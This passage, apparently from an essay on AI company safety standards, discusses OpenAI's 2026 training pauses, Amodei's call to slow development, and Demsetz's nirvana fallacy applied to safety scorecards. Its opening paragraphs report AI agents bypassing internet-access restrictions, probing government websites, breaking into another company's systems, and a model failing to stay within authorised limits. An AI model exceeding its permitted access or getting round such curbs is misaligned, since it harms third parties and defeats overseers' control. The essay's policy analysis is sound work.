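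In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traces this to an agent that got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

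So competition doesn't make every pause impossible, since a company can stop valuable work for weeks, and withhold a finished product, without waiting for its rivals. But the pauses don't contradict Karnofsky, who predicted only that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of this sort of policy. The pauses were short or open-ended, and the reports attribute OpenAI's to incidents rather than to a threshold in its framework.

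That may be why they happened. People can dispute whether a test score shows that a model is dangerous, but nobody at OpenAI could dispute that its agents had broken into another company's systems. A commitment to pause after certain incidents might be easier to keep than one that depends on capabilities. But it takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it is no use if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

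The pauses don't show that a company could stop alone for a year or that rivals would follow. Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's wider pause (9to5Google). One announcement doesn't show how much OpenAI lost or what Google would have done during a longer pause. OpenAI also judges for itself when its safeguards are good enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it stopped for long enough.

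Between the two rounds of pauses, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic's commitment supports classing outside scrutiny as something one company can do alone.

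The other two steps need partners, and not everyone was willing. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also face antitrust claims.

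### Do the standards compare companies with an impossible ideal?

In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz criticised fellow economists who compared actual markets with a perfect arrangement, found the markets wanting, and concluded that the government should step in. They hadn't checked whether a real government would do better. Demsetz called this the "nirvana" approach, and people now call it the *nirvana fallacy*. He also named three related mistakes: assuming that the alternative must be better, treating its benefits as free, and imagining that people will behave differently from how they do.

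It is a fallacy to reject a real option because it falls short of an ideal, without showing that a better option is available. Using a demanding standard isn't a fallacy in itself, and whether someone makes this mistake depends partly on the kind of standard they use.

The GovAI survey mostly avoids the nirvana fallacy, which is to judge real options against an unattainable ideal, because companies could carry out most of the 50 practices individually. Its weakness is closer to what Demsetz called the fallacy of the free lunch, which is to ignore costs, because its statements did not include the cost of each practice. A reader could still commit the nirvana fallacy by criticising a company for not doing all 50 at once.

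Of the list writers, Yudkowsky comes closest to committing this fallacy, with his verdict that no AGI project was worth joining. A researcher with a job offer, however, should compare how the project would go with and without her. Yudkowsky could answer that declining is a real option and that her help would mainly bring the catastrophe forward. If so, he isn't committing the fallacy, but his conclusion then depends on that prediction and not on how far the project falls short of his ideal. Stein-Perlman largely avoids the problem by asking only for what a responsible company should do alone. STREAM avoids it too, since its recommendations require little extra work from companies.

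A reader who compares a company's SaferAI score with 100% risks the nirvana fallacy, but comparing it with the "peer ceiling" of 51% mostly avoids this. Demsetz might still object that a company which adopted the whole combination of its peers' commitments could find that some of them need the same staff.

The Future of Life Institute's Index sets the least feasible standard, since nobody knows how to give the guarantees it required for an A in existential safety in 2025. A low grade may still be fair, but it doesn't by itself show what the company should do next. The recommendation that Anthropic restore its pause commitment needs a comparison of real alternatives, such as the one Williams and Freund made.

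Company commitments and laws, by contrast, tend to require too little. Karnofsky observes that, in the current political environment, governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Every leading company can meet a standard with only such requirements, even as the danger grows.

People who appeal to the nirvana fallacy can also overlook available options. Anthropic can't bring about a mutual pause immediately, but companies and governments can make one more or less likely by what they say and support. Critics who ask Anthropic to campaign for a pause are therefore proposing something it can do, even though the campaign's success is uncertain.

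A stronger defense of standards that no company meets is that they can still measure the remaining risk. In a hypothetical example, a model without safeguards has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the best available safeguards lower this to 3%, and an acceptable level would be 0.1%. A company that uses every available safeguard deserves full credit for effort, but the risk is still thirty times the acceptable level. If the scorers removed every criterion that nobody can meet, the company's score would rise but the risk would stay at 3%.

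A low score shows which protections are missing, but no existing scorecard measures how much danger each one would remove. Knowing what is missing is still useful, particularly for people who must decide whether anyone should build the next model.

Anthropic's new policy still lists what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says its Risk Reports will describe the gaps between that list and its own safeguards. For now, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account of those gaps, because the policy requires an independent review only in narrow circumstances.
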